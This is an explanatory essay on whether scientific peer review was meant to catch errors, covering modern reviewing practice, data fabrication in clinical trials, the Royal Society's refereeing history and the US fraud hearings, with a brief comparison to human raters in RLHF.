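# Whether scientific peer review was ever meant to catch errors

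## What does a reviewer do, and what would it mean to catch an error?

In peer review, the editor of a scholarly journal sends a manuscript to experts in its field and weighs their opinions before deciding whether to publish it. Journals call these experts reviewers or, in older usage, referees. When experimenters plant errors in a manuscript, reviewers fail to report most of them. Many editors and researchers respond that finding errors was never the job. They say a reviewer judges whether a paper is relevant and credible enough to deserve readers. *Validation vs. Filtration and Designation* (2013), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, made a version of this argument, that defining peer review as validation shows it at its weakest and overlooks the filtering it does more reliably.

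### From submission to decision

Suppose a team of doctors has tested a new tablet for chronic back pain. They gave it to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and after four weeks asked everyone to rate their pain from 0 to 100. The average rating was lower in the tablet group. The doctors write this up and send it to a medical journal.

An editor reads the manuscript first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which journals call a desk rejection. Most journals desk-reject a large portion of their submissions because the editor finds them off-topic or too weak to be worth a reviewer's time, according to *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025). Editors at the medical journal *Anaesthesia* desk-rejected 44 of the 122 randomised trials they received over nine months in 2023 and 2024 (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*).

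If the back-pain trial gets past the editor, the editor must find reviewers, which has become harder. Silverchair, a publishing-technology company, found in records from the submission system ScholarOne that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations for every review they obtain, nearly double the 2018 figure. Two to four people usually review a paper, according to Barnett, Allen and colleagues (2024) in *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations*. Each of them reads it, judges it by criteria such as novelty, soundness, relevance and presentation, recommends a decision and writes comments for the authors. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) lists these duties for its own field, but a medical reviewer would recognise them. Soundness means that the methods are appropriate and the conclusions follow from the results, whether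 or not anyone finds them important.

Reviewers usually choose their recommendation from a short list, which at the journal *BMJ Open* is accept, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The editor then decides, and outsiders know little about how. Aczel and colleagues admit that their evidence is anecdotal, but they think that editors in geophysics and computer science mostly follow the tenor of the reviews, while in psychology and philosophy two editors at the same journal may work quite differently.

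All this takes weeks. At one eye-research journal, the average wait for a first decision was 41 days in 2024, according to *Behind the Scenes at Investigative Ophthalmology & Visual Science*. Reading takes up very little of such a wait. Barnett and colleagues surveyed reviewers at three journals in 2022 and 2023 and found that the median review took three hours, and the middle half of reviewers spent two to six. Other surveys give higher figures. In *Scientific sinkhole*, a study of what reviewing costs, the median was four hours for a first review and two for a revised version. At three hours each, three reviewers would spend a total of nine hours on the back-pain trial.

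They would spend those hours on the text, the tables and the figures. They would probably not have the spreadsheet of patients' scores or the code that turned the scores into averages, and they would not visit the clinic. Bramley followed 68 of the trials that *Anaesthesia* sent out for review. Of these manuscripts, 53 had no statement about access to the patient-level data, and 66 had none about access to the code. Yet when the journal asked, it received data for 59 trials and full code for 24. Authors waiting for a decision have a strong reason to oblige an editor, so they might be less forthcoming later. Still, reviewers lack the data partly because nobody asks for it. Most of the researchers interviewed for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* who had reviewed papers said that reviewers don't request data if the conference does not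 require authors to share it.

*A scientist says that peer review is obsolete* (2022), written by a biologist for Why Evolution Is True, notes that even reviewers who get the data rarely redo the analysis. *Post-Publication Peer Review*, in The Rheumatologist, is by a physician who does not typically recalculate the P values when reviewing a paper and assumes that real data lie behind the tables.

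### Faults on the page, faults in the data, and fabrication

Whether a reviewer could have caught an error depends on where it is. The back-pain trial can have three different kinds of error.

An attentive reviewer with some training in trial design can catch some errors by reading the paper, without seeing the trial's data. Suppose the authors report in their methods section that patients who came to the clinic on Mondays and Wednesdays got the tablet and everyone else got the placebo. This is biased randomisation, because the nurse who books appointments can tell which treatment a patient will get and can steer the worst cases towards the placebo days, even unintentionally. Or suppose the authors conclude that the tablet gives lasting relief, although they followed nobody beyond four weeks.

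Other errors are in the data or the code. Suppose 20 patients in the tablet group dropped out because of side effects, against 5 in the placebo group, and a clerk typed 0 for each missing score. If the patients who stayed averaged 50 in both groups, the tablet did nothing for them. But 0 means no pain on this scale, so the code counts the dropouts as pain-free. The tablet group's average becomes (80 × 50 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 40, and the placebo group's becomes (95 × 50 + 5 × 0) / 100 = 47.5. The authors report both averages in good faith, and the 7.5-point difference looks like the effect of a modest painkiller. A sharp reviewer might ask what happened to the dropouts if the paper mentions them; otherwise nothing in the paper reveals the mistake.

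Another problem is fabrication. A research assistant who is 60 patients short might copy 60 earlier rows, change the ages slightly and hand in a full spreadsheet. The resulting tables can look ordinary.

The best evidence on how much the missing data matter again comes from *Anaesthesia*. Carlisle (2020), one of the journal's editors, examined 526 submitted trials in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*. Carlisle counted data as false if they contained problems such as duplicated rows, impossible values or wrong calculations, whether or not the authors knew. Carlisle found false data in 44% of the 153 trials with patient-level data, but could identify them in only 2% of the other 373. Some of this gap reflects which trials were checked, because the journal at first requested data only from trials that already looked suspicious, and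 later routinely requested them from the countries that submitted most. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 trials from the later part of the same period, so their work is not independent confirmation, but one of their results is hard to explain by selection alone. The journal had judged 35 of these trials bad enough to warrant retraction if they had been published, and it held patient-level data for all 35. None of the 71 trials without such data received that verdict. The researchers also could not reliably pick out the bad trials by features that a reader can see, such as sample size or the number of authors.

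Problems with the data are sometimes visible without the spreadsheet. Carlisle became suspicious of one trial because the authors reported 32 rates and every numerator was an even number. In another, 21 of the 23 P values were wrong. Even with the spreadsheet, a reviewer can miss problems. Carlisle, who had years of practice at this, overlooked repeated runs of numbers in one file until the paper's fourth revision, when the authors explained that a medical student had made the data up. In another file, of 536 rows and 91 columns, Carlisle found the copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight, which a volunteer with three hours seems unlikely to do.

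Much of the public defence of peer review concerns fabrication. *Why our peer review system is a toothless watchdog*, by the journalists Oransky and Marcus, collects statements from editors, publishers and others about what review is not designed to do, including detecting fraud and plagiarism. The historian of science Melinda Baldwin explained why in an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen. Referees assume that authors are honest, and a referee who suspects otherwise must choose between accusing them in writing, speaking privately to the editor, and recommending rejection on other grounds, all of which are awkward. Baldwin could not think of a documented case in which referees had exposed a fraud before publication. Three people, including an editor and someone who works in research integrity, commented beneath the interview that reviewers do detect fraud. The third had seen it happen a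 few times and said that nobody had made those cases public, so the public record probably understates what reviewers catch.

None of this applies to the Monday-and-Wednesday rule. An author who openly describes a bad method is not deceiving anyone, so even a reviewer who trusts the author completely has all the information needed to object. Review may never have been meant to detect fraud, but that would not explain why reviewers missed errors that were visible in the manuscript.

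### Judging a paper and verifying it

A reviewer makes a plausibility judgment when they read the back-pain manuscript and think that the tablet could well work, that the trial is large enough to be informative, and that other pain specialists ought to see it. This is an expert's opinion, from reading alone, that the methods and claims are credible enough to be worth others' attention. The judgment can be competent even if the result is false. The 7.5-point difference is plausible, and a reviewer who says so has made no mistake about the evidence on the page. Accepting the Monday rule would be a mistake, however, because the reviewer has read the rule and it makes the result less credible.

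An overall judgment is a single verdict or score, such as "minor revisions" or 7 out of 10, that combines several qualities without checking each one separately. A reviewer may reach it because the paper is well written and the question matters, despite some unease about the randomisation that was almost enough to change the verdict. The verdict does not show that unease. Barnett and colleagues asked reviewers to divide 100% among the recommendations they had considered, and only 23% of reviewers assigned all of it to the recommendation they had given.

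Journals could ask reviewers to judge rigour and importance separately. McGargill, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, had reviewers score 18 manuscripts on each using different forms. Among reviewers who filled in both, the two scores had a correlation of 0.73, though some manuscripts were rated rigorous but unimportant. The pilot was small and used volunteers, but it suggests that a reviewer who gives a single verdict is combining judgments they can partly tell apart.

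Verification means establishing that a result is correct by redoing the work or checking it independently. For the back-pain trial, someone would have to obtain the spreadsheet, trace how the averages were calculated, and ask why 20 people in severe pain suddenly had none. Rerunning the original code would only return 40 and 47.5 again, with the zeros still included. Catching the invented patients would take even more work, either a comparison with the clinic's own records or a new trial. Even the prospect of a check seems to have some effect. After *Anaesthesia* requested data, and before anyone had examined them, authors wrote back about six of Bramley's 68 trials to say that they had found errors in their own manuscripts.

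These distinctions change what it means to "catch" an error. The *British Medical Journal* once sent reviewers a paper with eight planted errors. One reviewer later recalled, in a letter to Times Higher Education, telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering a fuller critique if they wanted one. That review would score at most three out of eight, even though it gave the editors all they needed to decide whether to publish. The letter is one person's recollection, and its defence applies only to reviewers who recommended rejection. Still, a detection rate, the share of known errors that reviewers report, measures something narrower than whether the advice was good.

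### Three senses of "meant"

The claim that peer review was never meant to catch errors can be a claim about history. Its truth would then depend on what the people who set up refereeing wanted from it, and those people may have wanted different things. The Royal Society in London was asking for independent referees' opinions by 1832, but Aczel and colleagues note that scientists largely worked without formal peer review until the 1970s.

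It can also be a claim about what journals now instruct reviewers to do. Aczel and colleagues first say that peer review is intended, among other things, to "correct errors", but a page later they say that the research community has no consensus on its function, which makes success hard to measure. A decade earlier, Patel (2014), writing from the publisher BioMed Central, had called its aims "poorly defined" in *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*. A general aim also doesn't specify how thoroughly a reviewer should check a paper. A publishing executive quoted by Oransky and Marcus says that reviewers do not recalculate P values, and that even specialist statistical reviewers often only check the methods and sample some of the data.

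Lastly, the claim can be about what readers rely on review to do. McGargill and colleagues list funders, regulators, universities, companies and people who decide on patients' care among those who base decisions on peer-reviewed work. Patel recalls that, as a junior doctor, he read a trial reporting that the drug simvastatin helped patients with diabetes. He and the other doctors assumed that competent people had reviewed the study, and treated the published result as true. Scientists are divided about what to expect. Discover's *Should Peer Review Catch Fraud* reports a poll of the blogger's Twitter followers, a self-selected group, in which just over half of the 719 respondents thought that reviewers ought to detect manipulated images.

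The three can differ for a single paper. Nineteenth-century referees had no concept of a randomised trial, so no founder could have intended them to catch the Monday rule. A present-day journal that asks reviewers about soundness has asked them to find it. A family doctor who prescribes the tablet relies on somebody having found both the rule and the zeros, although nobody who read the manuscript could have seen the zeros. A defender of peer review can reply that the doctor has misunderstood the system. That may be right, but it needs different evidence from the claim that reviewers did what the journal asked of them.

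### People who rate AI outputs

Companies that build AI systems also collect human opinions on work that nobody checks in full. They pay raters to read two or more answers from a model to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use many of these picks, called preference comparisons, to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters preferred tend to score higher. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater's pick may be an overall judgment, much like a reviewer's "minor revisions", that combines accuracy, clarity and tone in one choice. If the rater has not run the code or looked up the claim, a mistake that does not show on the page cannot count against the answer. A reviewer's oversight affects one paper, but a mistake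 that raters regularly overlook can shape the reward model and, through it, the training of the original model on requests that no rater ever saw. So it matters whether the companies wanted raters to find errors, what they tell raters to do, and what users assume somebody has checked.

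## What were referees asked to do before the 1970s?

Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society of London, started the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 and ran it as a private venture. He rarely consulted anyone, according to Baldwin (2017) in *In referees we trust?*. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965*, add that he worked hard to find enough material and did not choose among submissions as a modern editor does. Many scientists nonetheless believe that peer review is as old as the scientific journal, and the usual story is that Oldenburg asked experts which papers to print. Baldwin traces this story to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton.

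Yves Gingras, of the University of Quebec in Montreal, objected to Baldwin's account in a letter in Physics Today's *Peer review as conflict* (2017), pointing out that in March 1665 the Society's council ordered some of its members to review each issue of the *Transactions* before the council licensed it. But a licence was a permission to print, and the state wanted licensers to stop sedition and heresy. Moxham and Fyfe found that members usually looked at works casually and left hardly any trace of examining the *Transactions*. They know of one work that the Society refused to license, a 1679 treatise on bees whose author drew monarchist morals from mistaken natural history. So an error could count against a book, but the Society licensed about fifty others.

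### Early disclaimers

Denis de Sallo, who edited the *Journal des Sçavans* in Paris, told readers of its first issue in 1665 that he would report other people's ideas "without guaranteeing them". Haack (2007) uses this remark in *Peer Review and Publication* to show that editors have relied on authors' honesty from the beginning.

Haack's next example is the first volume of *Medical Essays*, which she credits to the Royal Society of Edinburgh. That society did not exist until 1783, and the volume was published in 1731 by a society of doctors in Edinburgh. The doctors explained that they passed each paper to the members who knew most about its subject, and printed nothing without "the mark of utility", as Baldwin (2020) quotes them in *Peer Review*. Haack adds a much stronger statement, in which the society disclaims all responsibility for the truth of facts, the soundness of reasoning and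 the accuracy of calculations. But Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues (2022), in *A History of Scientific Journals*, quote almost the same words from the first volume of the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society's *Memoirs*, which appeared in 1785, so Haack has probably combined the two prefaces. *Emerging trends in peer review* also confuses the Edinburgh societies, beginning its history with the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1732.

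The Edinburgh doctors therefore promised useful papers, but they did not disclaim responsibility for whether the papers were true. The Manchester society did, in a disclaimer it had copied from London.

### John Hill and the committee of 1752

The London disclaimer grew out of a public embarrassment. John Hill, an apothecary, actor and botanist, had published in the *Transactions* and hoped to become a fellow of the Royal Society, but in 1748 nobody nominated him. He then attacked the Society in two anonymous pamphlets and a book, *A Review of the Works of the Royal Society* (1751). He mocked an old report that hunters in Ceylon caught ducks by wading among them with a pot over the head, and proposed threading the ducks on a string with a piece of bacon instead.

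Not all of Hill's complaints were trivial. A critic in the *Monthly Review*, probably a fellow of the Society, thought his book would correct a number of errors in natural history. Hill hurt the Society most by assuming, as many readers did, that it had approved everything in the *Transactions*. Officially it had approved nothing, because its secretaries edited the journal in a private capacity, but few outsiders understood this.

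In January 1752 the editor of the *Transactions* died, when the Society's president was already incapacitated by a stroke. Within a week the Earl of Macclesfield reminded the council that the public, especially foreigners, thought the journal had the Society's approval. The council took over the journal and made its own 21 members a Committee of Papers to decide what to print.

Hill had proposed a stricter system, in which a committee with knowledge of each science, without the president and secretaries, would examine papers before the Society heard them and again before it printed them. The council's committee usually heard only the secretary's summary of a paper, though any member could ask for the full text. It then voted by secret ballot, and the rules forbade discussion. Fyfe and colleagues note that the committee had no means of debating whether an experiment was adequate or a conclusion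 valid. The ballot protected the president from blame for a bad paper and kept authors from learning which fellows had voted against them. In the decades around 1800 the Society printed about 65% of the papers it heard. It seldom heard papers on perpetual-motion machines and similar nonsense, because a fellow had to vouch for each paper first.

The Society explained its choices in an "advertisement" at the front of the journal. It selected papers for the importance or singularity of their subjects, or for the "advantageous manner of treating them". It did not claim to vouch for "the certainty of the facts, or propriety of the reasonings", which rested on the authors' credit or judgment. The Society reprinted this notice for two centuries. Moxham and Fyfe say it stopped in 1957, while Fyfe and colleagues say 1959.

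A disclaimer doesn't prove that nobody checked the papers, since a careful publisher may also want to avoid blame. The reformers may have been more concerned about inventors falsely claiming the Society's support than about whether papers were true, because a surviving draft of the advertisement discusses those inventors at greater length. But the procedure also suggests that nobody checked, because people who vote on summaries without discussing them are in no position to find a faulty measurement.

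At least one contemporary, the *Monthly Review*, thought this reasonable. In 1754 it described the journal's papers as hints that other people would develop by experiment and correct where necessary. This view relied on what is now called post-publication scrutiny, which is the criticism, replication and reuse of a paper after it is published.

### Paris, where reviewers repeated experiments

Members of the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris did much more, examining outsiders' observations in detail and writing joint reports on them. They might repeat the experiments or ask the author for new ones, and the process could take a year or more. They had reason to be thorough, because the king relied on the Académie to judge inventors' claims before he granted patents. The Académie's volumes typically came out two or three years late, whereas a paper could appear in the London *Transactions*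 within six months.

This was verification, at least some of the time, so "peer review was never meant to catch errors" is not true of everyone who reviewed papers in the eighteenth century. Gingras complained in the same letter that historians of refereeing look too little beyond Britain, and his complaint is justified on this question.

But the Paris model did not become the norm. When the Académie founded a weekly journal in 1835, it decided not to seek reports on papers before printing them, because they would delay publication. Baldwin describes nineteenth-century refereeing as almost entirely a British and American practice, and the British version came from the Royal Society, which had refused to vouch for the papers it published.

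### Written reports from 1832

In 1830 two fellows of the Royal Society attacked its way of choosing papers, and both wanted somebody competent to read each paper in full. The mathematician Charles Babbage published a report in which an internal committee asked for enough time to examine papers carefully and for direct contact with authors. The physician Augustus Granville argued that 21 men could not judge work in so many specialised fields.

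In March 1831 the Cambridge polymath William Whewell suggested that the Royal Society publish evaluations of new research, as the Paris academicians sometimes did. In November 1832 the Society's president, the Duke of Sussex, announced that the Society would print no paper in the *Transactions* without a written report on its fitness for publication. He admired the French reports because they could establish a discovery's importance and its place in existing knowledge. The Society's 1752 rules had already let the committee call in an expert fellow, though the minutes record only five such referrals between 1780 and 1815.

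One of the first attempts at a joint report shows how unclear the referee's job was. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock had to evaluate a paper by the astronomer George Airy. Lubbock disliked the way Airy had applied the mathematics of Laplace and Lagrange, but Whewell thought this was a difference of opinion that hardly affected the paper's merits. After several rounds of letters, Lubbock signed a report that gave an overall judgment. It called the paper valuable and acknowledged "some peculiarities" in the mathematical methods, wording that barely conveyed his doubts. Lubbock had been checking the mathematics while Whewell was assessing the paper's contribution, and the Society had not told them which to do.

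The Society soon gave up joint and public reports, and referees began writing separately and in confidence. Almost 300 of their reports from 1830 to 1848 survive. Referees had no formal criteria. They called papers valuable or important, or complained that the results were old and the prose too long. In 1831 Michael Faraday wrote of one paper that he would have to do experiments before he felt satisfied, but that he had no time for that, "nor should it be expected".

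According to Baldwin, referees in the 1840s and 1850s were supposed to warn of anything that might discredit the journal, and did not necessarily have to judge whether the findings were true. *Biomedical publishing* goes further and contrasts protecting a society's reputation with assessing the merits of articles. That contrast is too sharp, because the surviving reports are full of opinions about merit. Printing an obvious blunder would also have hurt the Royal Society's reputation, so even a referee who wanted only to protect it would have had to look for blunders.

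Most of the Royal Society's papers did not need a referee's approval to be published. From 1831 a second journal, the *Proceedings*, printed summaries of the papers read at the Society's meetings. The Society used referees for the *Transactions*, whose long, illustrated papers cost more to publish and brought more prestige. From 1840, fellows who had published in the *Transactions* paid less for life membership. By the 1850s it took only about 30% of submissions, and referees were largely deciding which acceptable papers should appear there.

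### The guidance of 1894

By the 1890s the Society was struggling to pay for its journals. Its treasurer, John Evans, warned the council in April 1894 about their rapidly rising cost, and in December the Society issued new guidance to referees. The Society asked them whether a paper should appear in full or abridged, whether any part was unnecessary or liable to give offence, and whether the author could use fewer illustrations, "with a view to economy". A paper in the *Transactions* had to mark "a distinct step in the advancement of Natural Knowledge". Referees were to keep their advice to the committee separate from any criticisms meant for the author.

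In the questions Moxham and Fyfe quote from this guidance, the Society did not ask referees whether the results were right. Referees could still include errors among their criticisms, but the Society asked specifically about pictures. From 1907 it also told referees what each paper would cost to print.

The Society's decisions about which papers to referee also suggest that catching errors was not the main purpose. Evans had wanted referees to examine every paper by an outsider, including those for the *Proceedings*, but the council refused. By the early twentieth century about 75% of submissions appeared in the *Proceedings*, usually on the authority of a secretary and the chairman of a subject committee, and only 12% appeared in the *Transactions*. In 1914 the Society gave the two journals equal intellectual standing, yet it still did not require referees for the *Proceedings*, where a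 strict page limit kept costs down. Short papers can contain errors too, so if keeping out errors had been the main purpose of refereeing, the Society would have had as much reason to referee the cheap papers as the expensive ones. The Society also wanted to publish the *Proceedings* quickly, which explains part of the difference.

### Referees who looked for mistakes

Nineteenth-century referees nevertheless pointed out logical flaws and errors of fact, according to *What was the function of early peer review?*, a University of St Andrews essay from the same research project as Moxham and Fyfe's article. In 1842 James David Forbes, professor of natural philosophy at Edinburgh, found some of the arguments in a paper by S. M. Drach "faulty". The other referee had seen merit in the paper's general character but deferred to Forbes, who knew the details better. A year later Airy, by then an experienced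 referee, recommended that the author of a paper on terrestrial magnetism express all the forces in the same units.

A referee could find these faults by reading the paper, as with the Monday-and-Wednesday rule in the back-pain trial. Referees could also check a mathematical proof almost entirely by reading the manuscript, but they couldn't verify an experiment that way, as Faraday had made plain. The anatomist Richard Owen once examined most of the preparations an author had described to check that the descriptions were accurate, but Fyfe and colleagues consider this unusual.

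Some referees made confident judgments about truth and got them wrong. In 1845 the Society rejected a paper by John Waterston on the theory of gases, which anticipated later work by James Clerk Maxwell. One referee had called it "nothing but nonsense", according to Gibson in *Perils of Peer Review*, a letter to The Scientist. Lord Rayleigh, then the Society's secretary, had the paper published in 1892. He concluded that learned societies hesitate to print work of uncertain value, and so are a poor outlet for speculative work by an unknown author. But the referee who called the paper nonsense was judging whether its physics made sense, and was trying to keep out an error.

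Scientists expected more of referees towards the end of the nineteenth century. The physiologist Michael Foster complained of "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science". Baldwin argues that scientists with such worries began to see the referee as a guardian of the whole scientific literature rather than of one society or journal. In the early twentieth century, American societies often called in referees when a paper looked questionable and the editor wanted help justifying a rejection, so a suspected mistake could be the reason for consulting one.

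In 1936, Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent the American journal *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor, John Tate, sent back a critical referee's report. Einstein replied that he had not authorised Tate to show the manuscript to specialists, dismissed the comments as erroneous and took the paper elsewhere. Physicists have since detected gravitational waves, so the criticism was well placed. But Einstein had reason to be surprised, because the same journal had printed his earlier paper with Rosen and Boris Podolsky on quantum mechanics without consulting a referee.

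### Polanyi's minimum standard

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the fullest early rationale for refereeing in *Science, Faith and Society* (1946). Polanyi argued that journals have limited space, so somebody has to choose what goes in. Cranks, bunglers and swindlers would flood the journals if editors chose papers by lot, and readers would never find the few good ones. He therefore held referees and editors responsible for maintaining a minimum standard by excluding whatever they considered "unsound or irrelevant".

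Publication was only the start of the testing. Other scientists would then doubt or reject a paper's claims while its author defended them, until opinion more or less settled and the result entered the textbooks. Polanyi also thought the arrangement depended on honesty, because no effective standard for detecting "safe charlatanry" would survive if every scientist set out each morning to practise it.

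Haack takes the words "unsound" and "minimum standard" to mean that nobody can expect review to guarantee truth, sound methods or rigorous statistics. That is right, but a referee whose job is to exclude unsound work still has to examine the methods and reasoning, and has fallen short if a plain fault gets through. Polanyi's view therefore contradicts the claim that reviewers were never meant to catch errors, though it supports the claim that they were never meant to verify results. However, this was one thinker's rationale, and no journal had issued it as an instruction.

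### What one society's archive can show

Moxham and Fyfe conclude that between 1665 and 1965 the Royal Society's committees and referees were "only intermittently concerned" with the reliability of research. The evidence supports this, since referees sometimes looked for errors but the Society seldom made that their main task.

The conclusion comes from the archive of one institution, the Royal Society. Moxham and Fyfe chose it because it covers the world's longest-running scientific journal, and they do not claim that modern peer review began only there. The Society was also unusual in refusing so firmly to endorse what it printed, which makes it a poor guide to an institution like the Paris Académie. Its records are incomplete, because the secret ballots recorded no reasons and fellows gave much of their advice aloud or in private letters. Granville, who had read the committee's minutes,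 believed that a competent member reported on every paper, although the minutes mention few such reports.

Medical journals may have had different aims from the Royal Society's, which matters for the *British Medical Journal*'s planted-error tests. The journal adopted refereeing early. Moxham and Fyfe date this to 1870 and *Emerging trends in peer review* dates it to 1893, though both cite the same historian, John Burnham. A study of what the journal asked its first referees to do would be more relevant to those tests than the Royal Society's worries about illustrations.

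The Royal Society's view changed too. In 1957 its assistant secretary told a meeting of librarians that "high-class refereeing" maintained the quality of scientific content in learned societies' journals. Ten years later the Society rejected a proposal to print unrefereed papers in the *Proceedings*, because standards might decline. The University of St Andrews essay dates the association between refereeing and quality control to the mid-twentieth century. The Society dropped its advertisement in the same period.

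Individual reports could still be slight. In 1953 the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin reviewed a manuscript by Francis Crick and James Watson on the structure of DNA. *Publishing rubbish*, a Horizons article on 1,600 reports from 1949 to 1954 that the Society has released, calls her report highly cursory.

### How refereeing spread, and when it became "peer review"

For most of this period, a scientist could publish in a respected journal without review by a referee. Commercial journals such as *Nature* and the *Philosophical Magazine* relied on their editors, who had to fill issues on a fixed schedule. As late as 1921, the editor of a neurology journal complained that it was hard to get enough material. Nobody thought less of a journal for lacking referees, and Baldwin calls the choice to use them logistical.

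After the Second World War, scientists wrote more papers, on subjects that a single editor could not follow. In 1955 members of the editorial board of *Science*, who had been refereeing hundreds of technical papers themselves, complained that the work was neither pleasant nor a good use of their time, and agreed to send papers to outside experts. Photocopiers later made manuscripts easier to distribute. *Physical Review* did not make refereeing a systematic policy for all papers until the 1960s. According to *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research*, the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* approved a list of outside assessors in 1972, *Nature* introduced peer review in 1973, and *The Lancet* did so in 1976. By 1985 at least three-quarters of the major scientific journals in the West relied on peer review.

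These dates weaken any appeal to the founders' intentions, because many leading journals adopted refereeing within living memory, for reasons that had little to do with the Royal Society's. David Davies made it standard practice at *Nature* when he became editor, to protect the journal from accusations of cronyism and elitism. An editor who wants fair decisions could still expect referees to look for mistakes, though not necessarily to find them all.

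The term "peer review" is also recent, though sources differ about its age. Moxham and Fyfe date it to the early 1970s, but in a note they cite the *Oxford English Dictionary* for a first use in 1967, about the evaluation of hospitals, and a first academic use in 1971. Baldwin finds it in the scientific press in the 1960s, for committees that judged grant applications and for doctors who assessed one another's work. These accounts mostly fit together if the phrase began in medicine and research funding and reached journals later. In 1973 the physician Irvine Page listed what "peer review" meant to different people and did not include the refereeing of journal articles. American scientists adopted the phrase for journals over the rest of that decade, which Baldwin connects with Cold War disputes over who should control public money for research.

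## When did peer review come to be expected to guard against error and fraud?

The American argument over public money for research peaked in 1975 and concerned grants rather than journals. Federal spending on research had multiplied by 25 between 1948 and 1953. By the early 1970s the economy was in trouble, and Republican congressmen John Conlan and Robert Bauman and Democratic senator William Proxmire accused the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, of wasting taxpayers' money. They attacked grants for projects including a middle-school sociology curriculum and a study of stress in rats and monkeys.

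Conlan also objected to how the NSF chose projects. The agency had consulted outside referees since its founding in 1950, when few funding bodies did, but Conlan claimed its staff often ignored them. He wanted applicants and the public to see every report with the referee's name on it. Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review* quotes him calling the agency "a creature of Congress" that had to answer to the taxpayers who supported it. The NSF replied that referees would not be candid without anonymity.

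At House subcommittee hearings in July 1975, almost every witness defended expert review. Baldwin quotes one who called it "an indispensable component of the decisionmaking process for allocating funds" and another who called it "an integral feature of 'the scientific method'". *Golden Fleece 2.0?* (2014) reports that the chairman, James Symington, declared that witnesses overwhelmingly thought the idea "fundamentally sound". The NSF set up an audit office to ensure its staff weighed both favourable and unfavourable reports, and it began sending applicants the full text of the reports on their proposals. The plans for closer congressional control failed.

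In *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of "Peer Review"* (2018), Baldwin traced how peer review came to seem central to science only in the late twentieth century. As she told The Scholarly Kitchen, scientists wanted public money but did not want congressmen choosing among their proposals, so they argued that evaluation by experts was the only legitimate way to tell good science from bad. The new term "peer review" helped them, because fewer people can claim to be a scientist's peer than can claim to be a referee. American scientists came to distrust journals that did not review papers systematically, which put pressure on editors abroad. In 1989 the editors of *The Lancet* complained that Americans expected far too much of peer review, and described their own reviewers as "advisers not decision makers". The editors still used more and more referees, because they feared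 losing American authors and readers. Baldwin develops the argument in her book *In Referees We Trust?* (MIT Press, November 2026), which shares its title with her 2017 article.

The scientists who defended the NSF did not need to claim that reviewers catch errors in results, because a grant proposal describes work that nobody has done yet. A referee can point out a flaw in the planned method, but otherwise can only judge whether the idea is plausible and deserves the money. A journal's reviewer, however, has finished results to look at. Once journals shared in the authority that scientists had claimed for grant review, readers could easily take "peer-reviewed" to mean that somebody had checked the results.

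Baldwin's account better explains why journals had to have peer review than why people thought refereeing protected quality. The Royal Society's assistant secretary was already connecting refereeing with quality in 1957. Haack notes that in 1968 the physicist John Ziman called the referee the "lynchpin" of the whole business of science. *Nature* adopted systematic review two years before the hearings. But until the 1970s a journal could keep a good reputation without referees, and within about twenty years hardly any could.

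### The fraud hearings

In 1980 the press reported four cases of alleged misconduct at leading American research centres. Elias Alsabti was accused of plagiarising almost 60 papers on cancer, and John Long of Massachusetts General Hospital later admitted fabricating data. *Congressional Activities Regarding Misconduct and Integrity in Science* (Gold, 1993), written by a congressional staff member, describes the hearings that Albert Gore, then a congressman, held in the spring of 1981. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, testified that the press had "grossly exaggerated" the problem. He said that fraud was bound to be detected because it occurred in a system that worked in an "effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Two journalists who covered the hearing reported that the congressmen were first amazed and then angry.

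*The changing forms and expectations of peer review* (Horbach and Halffman, 2018) traces the expectation that review should stop fraud to this period. By its account, scientists who feared intervention by Congress used peer review as one of their main defences, and in the late 1980s people began to present it as a protection against misconduct. The two statements it quotes are weak evidence for this. Handler spoke of self-correction, and Donald Fredrickson, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), spoke of "scientific self-regulation". Both phrases could refer to scrutiny after publication, which also corrects errors. Handler's testimony also came in 1981, several years before the change the paper describes.

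A hearing in May 1986 supports them better. Walter Stewart and Ned Feder of the NIH had examined 18 papers, 88 abstracts and three book chapters by John Darsee, a cardiology researcher who had fabricated data at Emory and Harvard. They asked whether his co-authors, editors and referees could or should have known that the findings were false, and concluded that the co-authors and the peer review system had not been vigilant enough. The threat of libel suits delayed their article until January 1987, when *Nature* published it.

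The committee had asked another witness, Patricia Woolf, to discuss the issues that Stewart and Feder raised. Woolf thought that peer review worked reasonably well but could improve, and that scientists should strengthen their own review procedures, including peer review, as an alternative to government regulation. She suggested giving reviewers professional credit for their time. In Gold's account, neither Woolf nor the two NIH researchers argued that fraud was outside a referee's job.

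By 1988 many legislators had lost patience. Two House subcommittees held hearings on consecutive days that April, and three days later a federal court indicted the psychologist Stephen Breuning for falsifying research reports. Breuning had written at least a third of the papers on his topic between 1980 and 1983 (LaFollette, 2000, *The Evolution of the "Scientific Misconduct" Issue*), and others had used his conclusions to justify treating patients. His case counts against the argument that reviewers can let errors through because other scientists will find them later. Even after Breuning pleaded guilty, more than 50 of his articles remained in dispute for months because the journals would not retract them unless every author agreed.

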